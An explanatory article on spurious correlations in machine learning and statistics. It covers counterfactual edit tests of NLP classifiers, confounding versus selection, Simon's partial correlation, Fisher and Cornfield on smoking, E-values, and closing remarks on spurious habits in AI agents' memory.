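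The cue with the strongest association, an "always" or "every" in the first sentence and a "never" or "no" in the second, failed the test for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava treat this as evidence that a strong correlation does not guarantee that a model relies on the cue. That is true in general, but this result is weak evidence for it. The average fall was 7.4 points, almost the same as for negation, and the cue may have failed only because the test had 27 edited pairs, compared with 421 for negation.

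A human reviewer also checked 100 accepted edits, 50 from MNLI and 50 from a dataset of online comments. The edits preserved the correct label in 94 cases and removed the cue in 98. Five of the 50 MNLI edits changed the correct label, at least slightly. If a perfect predictor lowered its probability by 30 points on that 10% of pairs, the average would fall by 3 points, about the threshold for reliance. The falls of 11 to 15 points are much harder to explain by changed labels.

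### How these tests mislead

An edit often changes more than the feature. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score chatbot answers. When they asked a language model to change only the sentiment of a text, it nearly always corrected typos as well. Suppose a reward model ignores sentiment but deducts two points for typos. If a positive answer full of typos scores 6, its negative rewrite without the typos scores 8, so the reward model appears to prefer negative answers.

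Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting the text again, back to the original sentiment, and comparing the two rewrites. In our example, both rewrites lack typos and score 8, so the apparent effect disappears. They prove that this works on average if the accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score adds to that of everything else. The second condition would fail if, for example, the reward model penalised typos only in favourable answers.

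The edits in *UNMASK* have a similar problem, because they often remove several cues at once. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the measured fall is therefore an upper limit on what any one cue contributes. An edit can also remove too little. In their example, a sentence about temples in Nepal loses "neither" and "no one" but gains "cannot" and "unknown". The program's list of negation words includes "can't" but not "cannot", so the new sentence counts as free of negation. If a predictor reacts to "cannot" as it does to "not", the measured fall will understate how much it relies on negation.

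New test cases, like edited ones, can differ from the original cases in more than the feature being tested. Joshi and colleagues tested a version of RoBERTa on sentence pairs that share most of their words although the first sentence does not imply the second. It was right on 93.6% of such pairs from MNLI, but on only 56.2% of those from HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on shared words. The HANS pairs also require understanding things that are rare in MNLI, such as how "probably" changes a claim, so some of the errors may have nothing to do with shared words.

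Some edits produce text that people would hardly ever write. Feder and colleagues ask how anyone could turn a book review into a restaurant review and leave everything else the same. If we changed "The pizza had a perfect thin crust" to "The sushi had a perfect thin crust", a reader might take the sentence as a joke, and we would learn little about the effect of the subject in ordinary reviews. Even a modest change can be ambiguous. Converting a text from American to British English clearly means replacing "colors" with "colours", but it is less clear whether "congress" should become "parliament".

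People can also mistake a fact about the predictor for a fact about the label. If we replace "not" with "also" and the prediction changes, the predictor may be right, because the true label may have changed too. Even when an edit doesn't change the label, a change in the prediction shows only that the predictor relies too much on the feature. In the online comments, removing words like "idiot" and "stupid" lowered BERT's probability that a comment was toxic by about 67 points. BERT relies heavily on these words, but insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, so removing them can change the true label.

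A prediction that stays the same after an edit can be just as misleading. Ravuru and Srivastava also tested cues in film reviews, including "superb" and "terrible", and found that BERT relied on none of them. Their edits had to keep each review's sentiment, so a favourable review without "superb" still praised the film with other words. Changing "superb" to "terrible" instead could well have changed both the prediction and the true label.

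## Telling confounding from other reasons a feature is predictive

If we change a feature in many cases and the label stays the same every time, the feature probably doesn't affect the label. But we can't yet say that a common cause links the two, because a feature can predict a label for other reasons, and several of them can apply at once.

*Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (Carey, Ansanelli and colleagues, 2025) discusses a correlation between obesity and death among hospital patients. Obesity may cause some of the deaths by worsening heart disease. Some other illness may both cause weight loss and shorten lives. Looking only at hospital patients may also distort the correlation, because underweight people in hospital often have a serious disease. Obese patients could therefore die less often than thin ones even if obesity is associated with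 a higher risk of death in the general population.

If we leave aside chance and shared trends over time, four simple graphs cover the main possibilities:

| Graph | Example | Does changing the feature change the label? |
|---|---|---|
| feature → label | adjective → sentiment, as judged by a reader | Yes |
| label → feature | flu → fever | No |
| feature ← common cause → label | needle ← air pressure → storm | No |
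| feature → inclusion in the data ← label | one coin → bell ← other coin (explained below) | No |

An invariance test rules out only the top row. Fever is a good predictor of flu, even though lowering the fever doesn't cure the flu. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the general point that in a chain A → B → C, we can predict B from its effect C with no confounder involved. To tell this case from confounding, we would have to change the label. Curing the flu would bring the fever down, but preventing a storm wouldn't change the barometer reading.

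When reviewers form an opinion before they write, that opinion leads them to use the word "delicious", just as an illness causes a fever. Few people would call the correlation between the opinion and the word spurious.

Real features often fit more than one causal graph. In MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, a "never" in the second sentence can make it contradict the first. But as Veitch and colleagues note, crowdworkers wrote the second sentence to match a label they had already been given, so the label also caused the "never".

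### When selection links the feature and the label

*Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) gives the simplest example of selection. Someone tosses two coins and rings a bell if at least one lands heads. The tosses are independent. But if we hear the bell and see a tail on one coin, the other must be a head, whereas if we see a head, the other is a head only half the time. So among tosses that rang the bell, each coin helps predict the other. If we treat one coin as the feature and the other as the label, the two have no common cause, and the label is counterfactually invariant to the feature because turning over one coin would not turn over the other.

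Selection can also produce our restaurant reviews. Suppose a website receives 2,560 reviews in which food and sentiment are unrelated, and an editor who loves pizza and hates sushi throws away three-quarters of the reviews that disagree:

| Review | Submitted | Published |
|---|---|---|
| pizza, positive | 640 | 640 |
| pizza, negative | 640 | 160 |
| sushi, positive | 640 | 160 |
| sushi, negative | 640 | 640 |

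The published column is identical to the totals from the grammar with α = 0.6 and from the easy-going and fussy reviewers. If we change the subject of the published reviews, half are positive whichever food we write in, as before.

We could detect the editor's selection by experimenting on the submissions. If we write "pizza" in all 2,560 before the editor reads them, the website publishes all 1,280 positive reviews and a quarter of the 1,280 negative ones, which is 320, so 80% of the published reviews are positive. If we write "sushi" instead, 20% are positive. If the association came from two types of reviewer and there was no editor, 50% would be positive with either word. Carey and colleagues use this contrast to show that selection and a hidden common cause are different structures, even when they produce identical data without an intervention.

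The experiment can also mislead someone who sees only the published reviews. They would find that writing "pizza" raised the share of praise from 50% to 80%, and could easily conclude that the subject affects the sentiment. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs with Latent Confounders and Post-treatment Selection* that selection after an intervention can mimic a causal response in this way.

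Usually, though, selection happens before the intervention. For instance, people in a drug trial already have the disease. *When Selection Meets Intervention* (2025) describes a hypothetical trial that admits only Alzheimer's patients. The example assumes that blood glucose and hearing are unrelated but both contribute to the disease. Among the patients, high values of one go with low values of the other. A treatment that lowers their glucose doesn't change their hearing. A standard algorithm would then wrongly infer that hearing affects glucose, because changing an effect doesn't change its cause either.

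The imaginary editor is much stricter than most real filters. In a study of families in south-west England, Munafò and colleagues found that a genetic score for smoking was unrelated to whether mothers had a degree (an odds ratio of 1.01 among 7,046 mothers, where 1 means no association). In a smaller sub-study, a higher score went with having a degree (1.20 among 791). Smokers were less likely to be in the sub-study and graduates more likely, which would produce an association in this direction. The evidence is thin, since the confidence interval starts at 1.02. Munafò and colleagues also simulated a study with half a million volunteers, and the false associations it produced were tiny. Mild selection is therefore a poor explanation for an association as strong as 0.6.

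Selection can be much more severe when researchers study only the very best. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed data on 34,839 top scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players. Better early performance predicts better later performance among young people and adults below the top level, but the correlation is negative among adults at the highest levels. They call for new theories of how excellence develops.

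The preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* argues that selection alone can make a helpful predictor look weak or harmful in samples of elite performers. Someone who reached the top without early promise probably had some other advantage. Simulations and data from chess and athletics support the argument, though they don't prove that selection explains the whole reversal. The preprint also finds that such patterns depend strongly on how narrowly researchers define "elite", so it is sensible to try a wider definition before telling young athletes to practise less.

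In epidemiology, *A structural approach to selection bias* (2004) uses causal graphs to distinguish confounding from selection bias. Confounding comes from a common cause, while selection bias comes from looking only at cases that share a value of a common effect. The feature and the label need not affect selection themselves, because their causes can affect it instead.

The distinction changes what we should look for in data. In the earlier example of "helpful" votes, the amount of detail in a review was unrelated to its sentiment, and holding the number of votes fixed created an association. Suppose instead that there is no common cause, but the website hides unfavourable reviews that have few votes:

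detail → votes → shown ← sentiment

The unfavourable reviews that remain visible have many votes, so they tend to be detailed. This creates an association between detail and sentiment that disappears when votes are held fixed. An invariant predictor that uses only the detail would therefore fail the test for confounded data but pass the test that Veitch and colleagues derive for selected data.

Some researchers use the word "spurious" for more than confounding. Feder and colleagues require only that some factor be informative about both the features and the label, and that its link with the label not be guaranteed to hold in general. Selection can meet this definition but not the narrower, classical one, which requires a common cause.

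### The case against every single word

So far we have assumed that some words have a legitimate correlation with the label. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that no word does in tasks that require understanding language. With two labels, each should have probability 0.5 given any single word, and they count every departure from this as spurious, regardless of its cause.

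The best example is the word "amazing". A film review that contains it is probably favourable, but a competent reader would never judge the review by that word alone, because it can appear after "not", in a sarcastic remark or in praise of a different film. Context can change what almost any word implies about a review. On this view, the correlation reflects how often reviewers happen to use "amazing" as sincere praise for the film under review, which is a fact about their habits and not about how words combine to form meaning.

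How often reviewers use negation can differ from one source of text to another. A predictor that relies on negation being rare will do badly where it is common, and we could hardly say that it understood the reviews even where it did well.

Gardner and colleagues also argue that these correlations are almost impossible to keep out of a dataset. They imagine a person who collects examples and, whenever a certain word appears with the "wrong" label, rejects the example with probability r and draws another. Among the examples with that word, the proportion with the favoured label becomes:

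P(label | word) = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0.75 this is 0.8, the same as for our editor's pizza reviews. A much weaker bias of r = 0.04 gives 0.51. Nobody would notice that difference in 100 examples, but with 40,000 examples, 0.51 is about four standard errors from 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way makes the bias easier to detect but doesn't reduce it.

Gardner and colleagues applied such a test to SNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs, and found a very large number of words associated with a label, including common ones like "for" and "to". They then gave a trained model single words as input. The model's probability for a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words with the strongest statistical evidence of a link to that label than for words with the weakest. Single words are strange inputs, as they acknowledge, so the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

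They write that exploiting the correlation with "amazing" helps if we only want to sort film reviews. They object to using it as evidence that a machine understands language.

The argument is hard to limit to single words. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a dataset of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once with each label, so the dataset meets the criterion. A program can still memorise the word pairs, and one that has learned that "very good" is positive will get "not very good" wrong.

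If we also required pairs of words to be uninformative, then triples, and so on up to the length of the longest text, there would be nothing left to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky add that most texts leave much of their context unstated, so people need default assumptions, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy.

### What negation does in Eisenstein's model

Eisenstein accepts that context matters but denies that "pizza" and "amazing" have the same status. We can easily imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but not reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. Replacing "amazing" also changes a review's sentiment, unlike replacing "pizza".

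To make the comparison exact, Eisenstein adds negation to the grammar. A positive review can say that the food "was delicious" or that it "wasn't greasy". A negative one can say that it "was greasy" or "wasn't delicious". Let β₊ be the share of positive reviews with the plain verb "was", and β₋ the share of negative reviews with it. For our 1,600 reviews, half of them positive:

| Wording | Sentiment | β₊ = β₋ = 0.9 | β₊ = β₋ = 0.5 |
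|---|---|---|---|
| was delicious | positive | 720 | 400 |
| wasn't greasy | positive | 80 | 400 |
| was greasy | negative | 720 | 400 |
| wasn't delicious | negative | 80 | 400 |

With both shares at 0.9, the verb by itself doesn't predict sentiment, since half of the reviews are positive with either verb (720 of 1,440 with "was" and 80 of 160 with "wasn't"). The adjective predicts it well, since 720 of the 800 reviews with "delicious" are positive. With both shares at 0.5, neither word predicts sentiment by itself. But in either column, changing "was" to "wasn't" reverses the sentiment of every review, and so does changing "delicious" to "greasy".

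The adjective and the verb can also switch roles. Suppose β₊ = 0.9 and β₋ = 0.1, as might happen if reviewers were reluctant to call food greasy and usually wrote that it wasn't delicious instead. "Delicious" would then appear in 720 positive and 720 negative reviews, and the verb would predict the sentiment 90% of the time.

The subject is uninformative only if α = 0, the verb only if β₊ = β₋, and the adjective only if β₊ + β₋ = 1. All three conditions hold only if α = 0 and β₊ = β₋ = 1/2. Eisenstein notes that a larger grammar would add more such conditions, so data that meet Gardner and colleagues' criterion should be extremely rare. The criterion can also be violated without the biases and priming effects that Gardner and colleagues blame, because reviewers normally write "was" more often than "wasn't".

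This is a good answer to the claim that all these correlations are alike, but it doesn't resolve the worry that habits may change. Eisenstein argues that frequencies are more likely to change from one setting to another than basic facts about words. The shares β₊ and β₋ are frequencies. If reviewers began to negate 90% of their verbs, "delicious" would appear mostly in complaints, even though its meaning hadn't changed. A predictor that uses only the adjective is therefore vulnerable, as Gardner and colleagues say.

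Reading the verb as well fixes it, because the two words together determine the right answer for any values of α, β₊ and β₋.

An association can vary between settings without being spurious in the causal sense. Feder and colleagues suggest that the word "boring" might count more heavily against a book than against a kitchen appliance. They don't call this correlation spurious, because the word directly affects the label in both cases.

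### Informative or not, invariant or not

We can now place each part of the sentence by two separate properties:

| | Changing it never changes the sentiment | Changing it can change the sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| **Informative** | Subject, if α = 0.6 | Adjective, if β₊ = β₋ = 0.9 |
| **Uninformative** | Subject, if α = 0 | Verb, if β₊ = β₋ = 0.9; verb and adjective, if β₊ = β₋ = 0.5 |

The row depends on how often reviewers combine certain words, so we can measure it from the data. The column depends on how the words affect the sentiment. A more balanced set of reviews can move the subject from the top row to the bottom, but cannot move the adjective into the left column.

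A classical spurious correlation has to be in the top left cell. The feature must therefore be informative, since a feature that carries no information about the label has no correlation to explain. Being informative is not enough, because the adjective is informative and affects the sentiment. Being in the top left cell is not enough either, since the subject would be there even if the pizza-loving editor had produced the association.

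The table also doesn't explain why many people feel that "not" is a worse basis for a prediction than "delicious", on the grounds that only "delicious" expresses an attitude. Eisenstein observes that neither criterion separates the two, since each word can be informative and each can reverse the sentiment. One possible justification is a preference for features that directly inform only a few labels across many tasks, since "not" matters to almost everything one could ask about a text.

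### Features that are needed but not enough

Joshi and colleagues divide the features that people call spurious into two kinds. Some are irrelevant, such as a director's name in a film review. Replacing the name hardly ever changes the sentiment and adding it hardly ever produces one, so its probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are both low, and a good predictor should ignore it. Other features are needed but not enough to determine the sentiment. The word "not", for example, often has a high probability of necessity but a low probability of sufficiency, so a good predictor has to use it.

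They define a feature's spuriousness as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency. They admit that this definition may be too strict, because context can change almost any feature's effect, so nearly every feature would count as at least a little spurious. This is close to the view of Gardner and colleagues. The useful part of their scheme is the probability of necessity, which distinguishes the director's name from "not".

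In Eisenstein's reviews, the probability of sufficiency of "wasn't" for the negative label is 1, even though the word isn't enough to make a review negative, since "wasn't greasy" is praise. The probability is computed only over reviews that aren't already negative, which excludes "was greasy". Every positive review with "was" says "was delicious", and changing the verb to "wasn't" makes it negative. The problem should be smaller in longer texts, where one added "not" seldom reverses a whole review.

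In 2022, Joshi and colleagues tested, mostly with RoBERTa, whether irrelevant and necessary features behave differently in training. Their irrelevant feature was "!!", which they added to the end of some MNLI sentences. Their necessary feature was word overlap, the share of words in the second sentence that also occur in the first.

In one experiment, researchers balanced the labels so that neither word overlap between the sentences nor a final "!!" predicted them. For each feature, they trained a model on one group of sentence pairs and tested it on the other. The "!!" made little difference, but models trained on pairs with high overlap did badly on pairs with low overlap, especially when the first sentence implied the second. A learned correlation between overlap and label can't explain this, because the training data had none. The researchers suggest that the two groups require different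 knowledge. For example, one pair might depend on knowing that "whole" means "entire", and another on knowing that northern Canada is cold.

Erasing word overlap from the model's internal representation of the text made accuracy drop sharply, but erasing "!!" hardly changed it.

These comparisons are not entirely fair, because anyone can add "!!" to any sentence, whereas pairs with high and low overlap are different sentences. Another experiment, with artificial data, avoided this problem by using the same feature in both roles. The label depended on whether the first two symbols in a sequence matched. In one version of the task the symbol 2 had no effect, and in the other its presence reversed the label.

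When the symbol had no effect on the label, it became harder to recover from the network's representation as its correlation with the label weakened. When the symbol reversed the label, it stayed easy to recover even with no correlation, because the network had to use it to predict the label, just as our predictor has to use the verb when β₊ = β₋.

The results for real text were more mixed. Discarding examples until the labels were balanced made "!!" much harder to recover. Of two other methods meant to weaken the correlation, one made only a small difference and the other made none. Word overlap stayed about as easy to recover as before, or became slightly easier.

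### Choosing a definition

Gardner and colleagues' criterion suits people who build tests of language understanding, because a program can score well without combining words if single words predict the answers. Test builders can find such words by counting, without a causal model. But a word that doesn't predict the answer alone may still determine it in combination with others, as "was" and "delicious" do, so counting can't identify which words a predictor should ignore.

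The causal definition is more useful for identifying which correlations may fail in a new setting. Eisenstein recommends focusing on features that are informative even though, under a plausible causal model, changing them would not change the label. Joshi and colleagues' distinction is useful for designing tests, because editing a needed feature can change the correct label, while editing an irrelevant one should not.

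Eisenstein's point about needing domain knowledge applies to all of these definitions. To know whether an editor produced the association in our reviews, we would need to know how the website operates. We put the subject in the left column because we know what "pizza" means. Even the requirement that single words be uninformative depends on the fact that context can reverse a word's meaning. That requirement would make no sense for a thermometer, whose reading is supposed to indicate a fever by itself.

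## Looking for evidence of a hidden common cause

Suppose we learn that no editor at the website rejects reviews. We now suspect that the reviewers' temperament explains why pizza reviews tend to be more positive than sushi reviews. If we can find out which reviewers are easy-going and which are fussy, we can compare pizza and sushi reviews by people of the same temperament and see whether the correlation disappears.

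In a 1954 article analysing this kind of check, Simon argues that we can't tell from two variables alone whether their correlation is genuine or spurious. We have to add other variables and assume enough about how they all affect each other to work out the strength of each link.

### Comparing like with like

There are only two temperaments in our example, so we can simply split the reviews into two groups. If the suspected cause were age or income, we might have only a few cases at each value. Researchers then often use the *partial correlation*, which is the correlation between the parts of X and Y that a straight-line relationship with U doesn't predict:

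r(XY·U) = (r_XY − r_XU × r_YU) / (√(1 − r_XU²) × √(1 − r_YU²))

Here r_XY is the ordinary correlation between X and Y, and so on. The product in the numerator is the correlation we would expect if X and Y were connected only through U. In our example, this accounts for the whole correlation:

(0.6 − 0.8 × 0.75) / (0.6 × 0.66) = 0

But we would hardly ever measure temperament perfectly. Suppose we use a questionnaire that puts 5% of people in the wrong group, so its result has a correlation of 0.9 with their true temperament. If its mistakes have nothing to do with the food or the review, its correlation with the subject is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and its correlation with the sentiment is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. The partial correlation is now:

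(0.6 − 0.72 × 0.675) / (0.694 × 0.738) ≈ 0.22

The 0.22 can be explained by looking at the 800 reviews by people whom the questionnaire classifies as easy-going. Only 112 of these reviews are about sushi, and 36 of those are by fussy people whom the questionnaire misclassified. As a result, 63% of the sushi reviews are positive, compared with 87% of the pizza reviews. Pizza still predicts a positive review, so we could easily conclude that the subject has some effect of its own.

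Collecting more reviews would only make us more confident in the wrong conclusion. With 1,600 reviews, the partial correlation of 0.22 is already about nine standard errors from zero. A worse questionnaire would hide the common cause almost completely. If its correlation with temperament were 0.5, the partial correlation would be 0.53, not much less than the original 0.6.

A correlation that remains after we try to hold a common cause fixed may still come entirely from that cause. Comparing only cases that share a common effect can also create a correlation, as selection does, so we have to be careful about what we hold fixed.

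### Why a vanishing correlation isn't enough

Now suppose that the partial correlation does vanish. Temperament might be a common cause, but there is another possibility. Perhaps eating pizza puts people in a good mood, and people in a good mood write favourable reviews:

pizza → good mood → praise

If these links also have strengths of 0.8 and 0.75, the reviews divide exactly as they did before, with "good mood" in place of "easy-going", and the partial correlation is again zero. But if we served everyone pizza, 90% of them would be in a good mood and 80% of the reviews would be positive. If temperament were the common cause, only 50% of the reviews would be positive.

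Simon's main point is that we can't distinguish these cases from the numbers, which he illustrates with two examples from Hans Zeisel's book *Say It with Figures*. In one, groups with a larger share of married people ate less candy, but the correlation nearly vanished when age was held constant. In the other, groups of female employees with a larger share of married women had more absences from work, but this correlation also nearly vanished when the amount of housework was held constant.

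Marriage can't change a person's age, so Simon treats age as a common cause of marriage and eating less candy, which makes the correlation between them spurious. Marriage gave women more housework, which kept them away from work, so the correlation between marriage and absence is genuine. The pattern of correlations is the same in both cases, so Simon distinguishes them by making assumptions about what could have caused what.

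A genuine correlation can involve many intermediate steps. Futility Closet's *Ship of State* (2010) reprints a story from Simon's *Administrative Behavior* about a statistician who finds that English counties with more "old maids" have larger clover crops. The women keep cats, the cats eat field mice, the mice are enemies of bumblebees, and the bumblebees fertilise the clover. Simon jokes that Parliament should consider the clover crop before paying people to marry. The correlation would vanish if we compared only counties with the same number of mice, but a marriage bonus would still reduce the crop.

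It is easy to forget this when the subject is more serious. The lecture slides *Important concepts expressed with simple graphical representations* ask whether the German labour market discriminates against women. In their data, 4.4% of women and 19.2% of men found a job placement. Most of the women had qualified in home economics and most of the men in mechanical engineering:

| Qualification | Women placed | Men placed |
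|---|---|---|
| Home economics | 15 of 415 (3.6%) | 2 of 55 (3.6%) |
| Mechanical engineering | 4 of 20 (20.0%) | 95 of 450 (21.1%) |
| Both | 19 of 435 (4.4%) | 97 of 505 (19.2%) |

The slides call the overall association a "spurious dependence", although their diagram shows field of qualification as an intermediate step. In Simon's sense, the association is genuine if gender affects what someone studies and that affects whether they find a job. The figures are some evidence that employers don't prefer men to equally qualified women, though the data include only 20 women engineers. The figures don't show that gender makes no difference to getting a job.

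Besides the causal order, Simon had to assume that all the other influences on X are uncorrelated with all the other influences on Y, as Denis and Legerski explain in *Causal Modeling and the Origins of Path Analysis* (2006). Simon regarded this as a claim about the world that doesn't come from the statistical data. Denis and Legerski think the assumption is very unlikely ever to be true, and conclude that most models of this kind shouldn't be called causal. They quote the sociologist Hubert Blalock, who wrote in 1964 that we can never test whether we have controlled for everything relevant.

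This is a good reason not to treat a partial correlation as proof. But a conclusion can still hold when an assumption is slightly false, and we may be able to calculate how false the assumption would have to be before a hidden cause could explain everything we see.

### Does every correlation need an explanation?

Simon's check requires us to have a particular third variable in mind. According to Reichenbach's *common cause principle*, if two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause that screens off one from the other, as air pressure does for the needle and the storm. If the principle is true, we could infer that a hidden common cause exists without knowing what it is, once we had ruled out selection and an effect in either direction.

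Correlations over time make it harder to find evidence of a hidden common cause. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, compared the annual death rate from 1866 to 1911 with the proportion of marriages held in the Church of England. Both fell, and their correlation was 0.95. By the usual formula, the odds against such a large correlation arising by chance were many millions to one.

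Yule imagined an enthusiast who attributes both declines to the progress of science. This would be a common cause of the kind Reichenbach's principle requires. Yule thought most people would agree that the correlation was "simply sheer nonsense", and that it would disappear if we had records for a much longer period.

The usual formula was wrong because it assumes that each observation is independent of the one before. If the death rate is low one year, it will probably be low the next year too, so 46 years of data contain much less information than 46 independent observations.

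Yule showed how bad this can get with two identical waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Their correlation over a whole cycle is zero. But if the records cover only a tiny part of the cycle, both waves look like straight lines, and the correlation is close to 1 when they move in the same direction and close to -1 when they move in opposite directions. Each happens half the time. With longer records, the largest possible correlation becomes smaller, but the possible values farthest from zero are still the most common. Yule said that this only suggests an explanation for the marriages and deaths, which don't follow such regular waves.

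The philosopher Elliott Sober used a similar case as a counterexample to Reichenbach. In *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices, and the Principle of the Common Cause* (2001), he supposes that the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain have both risen steadily for two centuries, for unrelated local reasons. Years with expensive bread also have high sea levels, but neither causes the other and they have no common cause.

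Looking harder for a common cause, such as industrial growth, doesn't help much, since Sober can stipulate that there isn't one, and Yule's enthusiast shows how easily we can invent one. The economist Kevin Hoover gave a better reply in 2003. Reichenbach's principle is about probabilities, whereas we calculate a correlation from a sample. If the averages of both quantities change over time, the usual measures of correlation are poor evidence that the quantities are probabilistically dependent.

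I find this mostly convincing, but if we pick a year at random from Sober's two centuries, learning that bread was expensive does raise the probability that the sea was high. More measurements from the same period wouldn't change this. The date would screen off one from the other, but as Yule said, it is hard to regard time itself as a cause. So we have to restrict the principle to cases where the probabilities don't change over time, or accept that it has exceptions.

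In practice, we can often compare changes instead of levels. Suppose the price of bread rises by 1 or 3 pence each year according to a coin toss, and the sea level rises by 1 or 3 millimetres according to another. After 50 years, the correlation between the levels will be about 0.99, but the yearly changes will be uncorrelated apart from chance. This method can miss a real common cause that acts slowly if other things dominate the yearly changes.

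Our restaurant reviews could have the same problem. If pizza became more popular over ten years while reviewers became more generous for some unrelated reason, pizza would correlate with praise when we pool the reviews from all ten years. We should compare reviews from the same month before we try to explain the correlation by temperament.

### Fisher's gene for smoking

By the late 1950s, many studies had found that smokers were much more likely than non-smokers to get lung cancer. Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics and a geneticist, wasn't convinced that smoking was the cause. Barrowman (2014) reports in *Correlation, Causation, and Confusion* that Fisher pointed to a correlation between apple imports and the divorce rate, which nobody would consider causal. Fisher was a smoker and a consultant to tobacco firms, but Barrowman thinks his general concern about inferring causation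 from correlation was valid.

Fisher suggested that some genes might both make people want to smoke and make them prone to lung cancer. In a 1958 letter to *Nature*, he gave some evidence for the link between genes and smoking. Smoking habits differed distinctly in 12 of 51 pairs of identical twins (24%), but in 16 of 31 pairs of non-identical twins (52%). This suggests that genes influence smoking, although identical twins may also have more similar upbringings and friends. The comparison did not test whether the same genes influence cancer.

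Fisher's hypothesis was reasonable. Barrowman describes a 1999 study which found that children who slept with a night light before the age of two were more likely to be short-sighted. Other researchers later showed that short-sighted parents were more likely to leave lights on at night. These parents may have passed on their short sight genetically, in which case the lights didn't matter. Those researchers could measure the parents' eyesight, but nobody could apply Simon's check to Fisher's hypothesis, because nobody could measure the unknown genes.

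Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues found a way around this in 1959 by asking how strong the hidden cause would have to be to explain the link with lung cancer if smoking had no effect. At the time, cigarette smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, a *risk ratio* (RR) of 9.

Let p₁ be the share of smokers who carry the gene and p₀ the share of non-smokers who do. Suppose carriers are g times as likely as other people to get lung cancer, whether they smoke or not. If we count the risk of a non-carrier as 1, the average smoker has a risk of 1 + p₁(g − 1) and the average non-smoker has a risk of 1 + p₀(g − 1). The risk ratio we observe is therefore:

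RR = (1 + p₁(g − 1)) / (1 + p₀(g − 1))

We can rewrite this as:

RR = (p₁ / p₀) × (1/p₁ + g − 1) / (1/p₀ + g − 1)

For the gene to explain the extra cancer, it must be more common in smokers, which makes 1/p₁ smaller than 1/p₀. The last fraction is then less than 1, so p₁/p₀ must be greater than RR. To explain a risk ratio of 9, the gene would have to be more than nine times as common in smokers as in non-smokers. Even if every smoker carried it, fewer than one in nine non-smokers could carry it.

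The gene must also increase the risk of cancer at least ninefold. The numerator of the original fraction is at most g (reached when all smokers are carriers), and the denominator is at least 1, so RR can't exceed g.

Cornfield and colleagues added that people who smoked more than two packs a day had at least 60 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. A gene that explained this would have to be at least 60 times as common in these heavy smokers as in non-smokers, and nobody had found any characteristic like that. Lung cancer had also become much more common within a few decades, which is too fast for a change in people's genes to explain.

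Barrowman notes that defendants in lawsuits can use "correlation doesn't imply causation" against causal claims in general. After Cornfield's calculation, that argument was no longer enough to defend cigarettes. A sceptic would need to propose a hidden cause strong enough to account for the correlation, and explain why nobody had noticed it.

Fisher was right that genes can affect both smoking and lung cancer. In 2008, three teams of geneticists reported that variants near some nicotine receptor genes are associated with lung cancer. But each copy raises the odds of lung cancer by only about 30%. The variants also make smokers smoke more, so at least part of the extra risk comes from smoking.

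### How strong would it have to be?

A ratio of 9 for each link is necessary but not sufficient. Let k be p₁/p₀, the number of times more common the gene is among smokers. For given values of k and g, the gene can explain the most when every smoker carries it, so that p₁ = 1 and p₀ = 1/k. The formula then becomes:

largest possible RR = kg / (k + g − 1)

If k and g are both 9, this is 81/17, or about 4.8, so a gene that only just met both of Cornfield's conditions could explain a risk ratio of at most 4.8.

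Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced the *E-value* in 2017 to summarise how strong both links would have to be together. It is the value E that k and g would need if they were equal. Setting both to E gives E²/(2E − 1) = RR, which is a quadratic equation:

E² − 2RR × E + RR = 0

E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 9, the E-value is 9 + √72 ≈ 17.5. A hidden cause could explain the whole association if it were 17.5 times as common among smokers and multiplied the risk of cancer by 17.5. One link could be weaker if the other were stronger. For example, a hidden cause that was 50 times as common among smokers would need to multiply the risk by only about 10.8.

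In the restaurant example, 80% of pizza reviews and 20% of sushi reviews are positive, so the ratio is 4 and the E-value is about 7.5. Easy-going people write 90% of pizza reviews and 10% of sushi reviews, a ratio of 9. Their reviews are positive 87.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for fussy people, a ratio of 7. Although 7 is below the E-value, the two ratios together could explain a ratio of up to 63/15 = 4.2, which is just above the observed 4.

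The E-value doesn't show whether a strong enough common cause exists. The calculation is the same whether or not we believe that people who like pizza are very different from people who like sushi. It also assumes that confounding is the only problem, so a large E-value doesn't rule out our pizza-loving editor, who creates the association through selection.

Several weak causes can also add up to a strong one. When we ask whether a hidden cause could be 17.5 times as common in smokers, we should consider not only a single gene but everything that differs between smokers and non-smokers, including their jobs, where they live and what they drink.

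### Spurious correlations in the memory of AI agents

*The Trap of Trajectory (2026)* applies Simon's check and an experimental one to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. Many agents store records of earlier tasks and retrieve the records of similar tasks when they start a new one. They may then copy a habit that was correlated with past success but didn't cause it.

The researchers used records from simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments, long conversations and online shopping. For each, they built a causal graph from the order of events, the known rules of the task and statistical tests. They then looked for correlated pairs of variables with no chain of causes from one to the other in the graph.

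In the household tasks, for example, going to the fridge first had a correlation of 0.62 with success. Agents go to the fridge when the task is to cool something, and they also tend to succeed at such tasks. When the researchers held the type of task fixed, the correlation fell to 0.03.

They also edited the records to produce one set where the suspected common cause was constant and another where it varied. For the household tasks and experiments, they replayed the task in the simulator with a variable fixed. For the conversations and shopping, one language model rewrote the relevant part and another checked the result for inconsistencies. A pair counted as spurious only if its partial correlation (or a similar measure for variables that aren't numerical) was indistinguishable from zero and the edited records showed a correlation only when the suspected cause varied. 21,972 pairs passed,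 including some whose correlation came from selection, for which the tests were slightly different.

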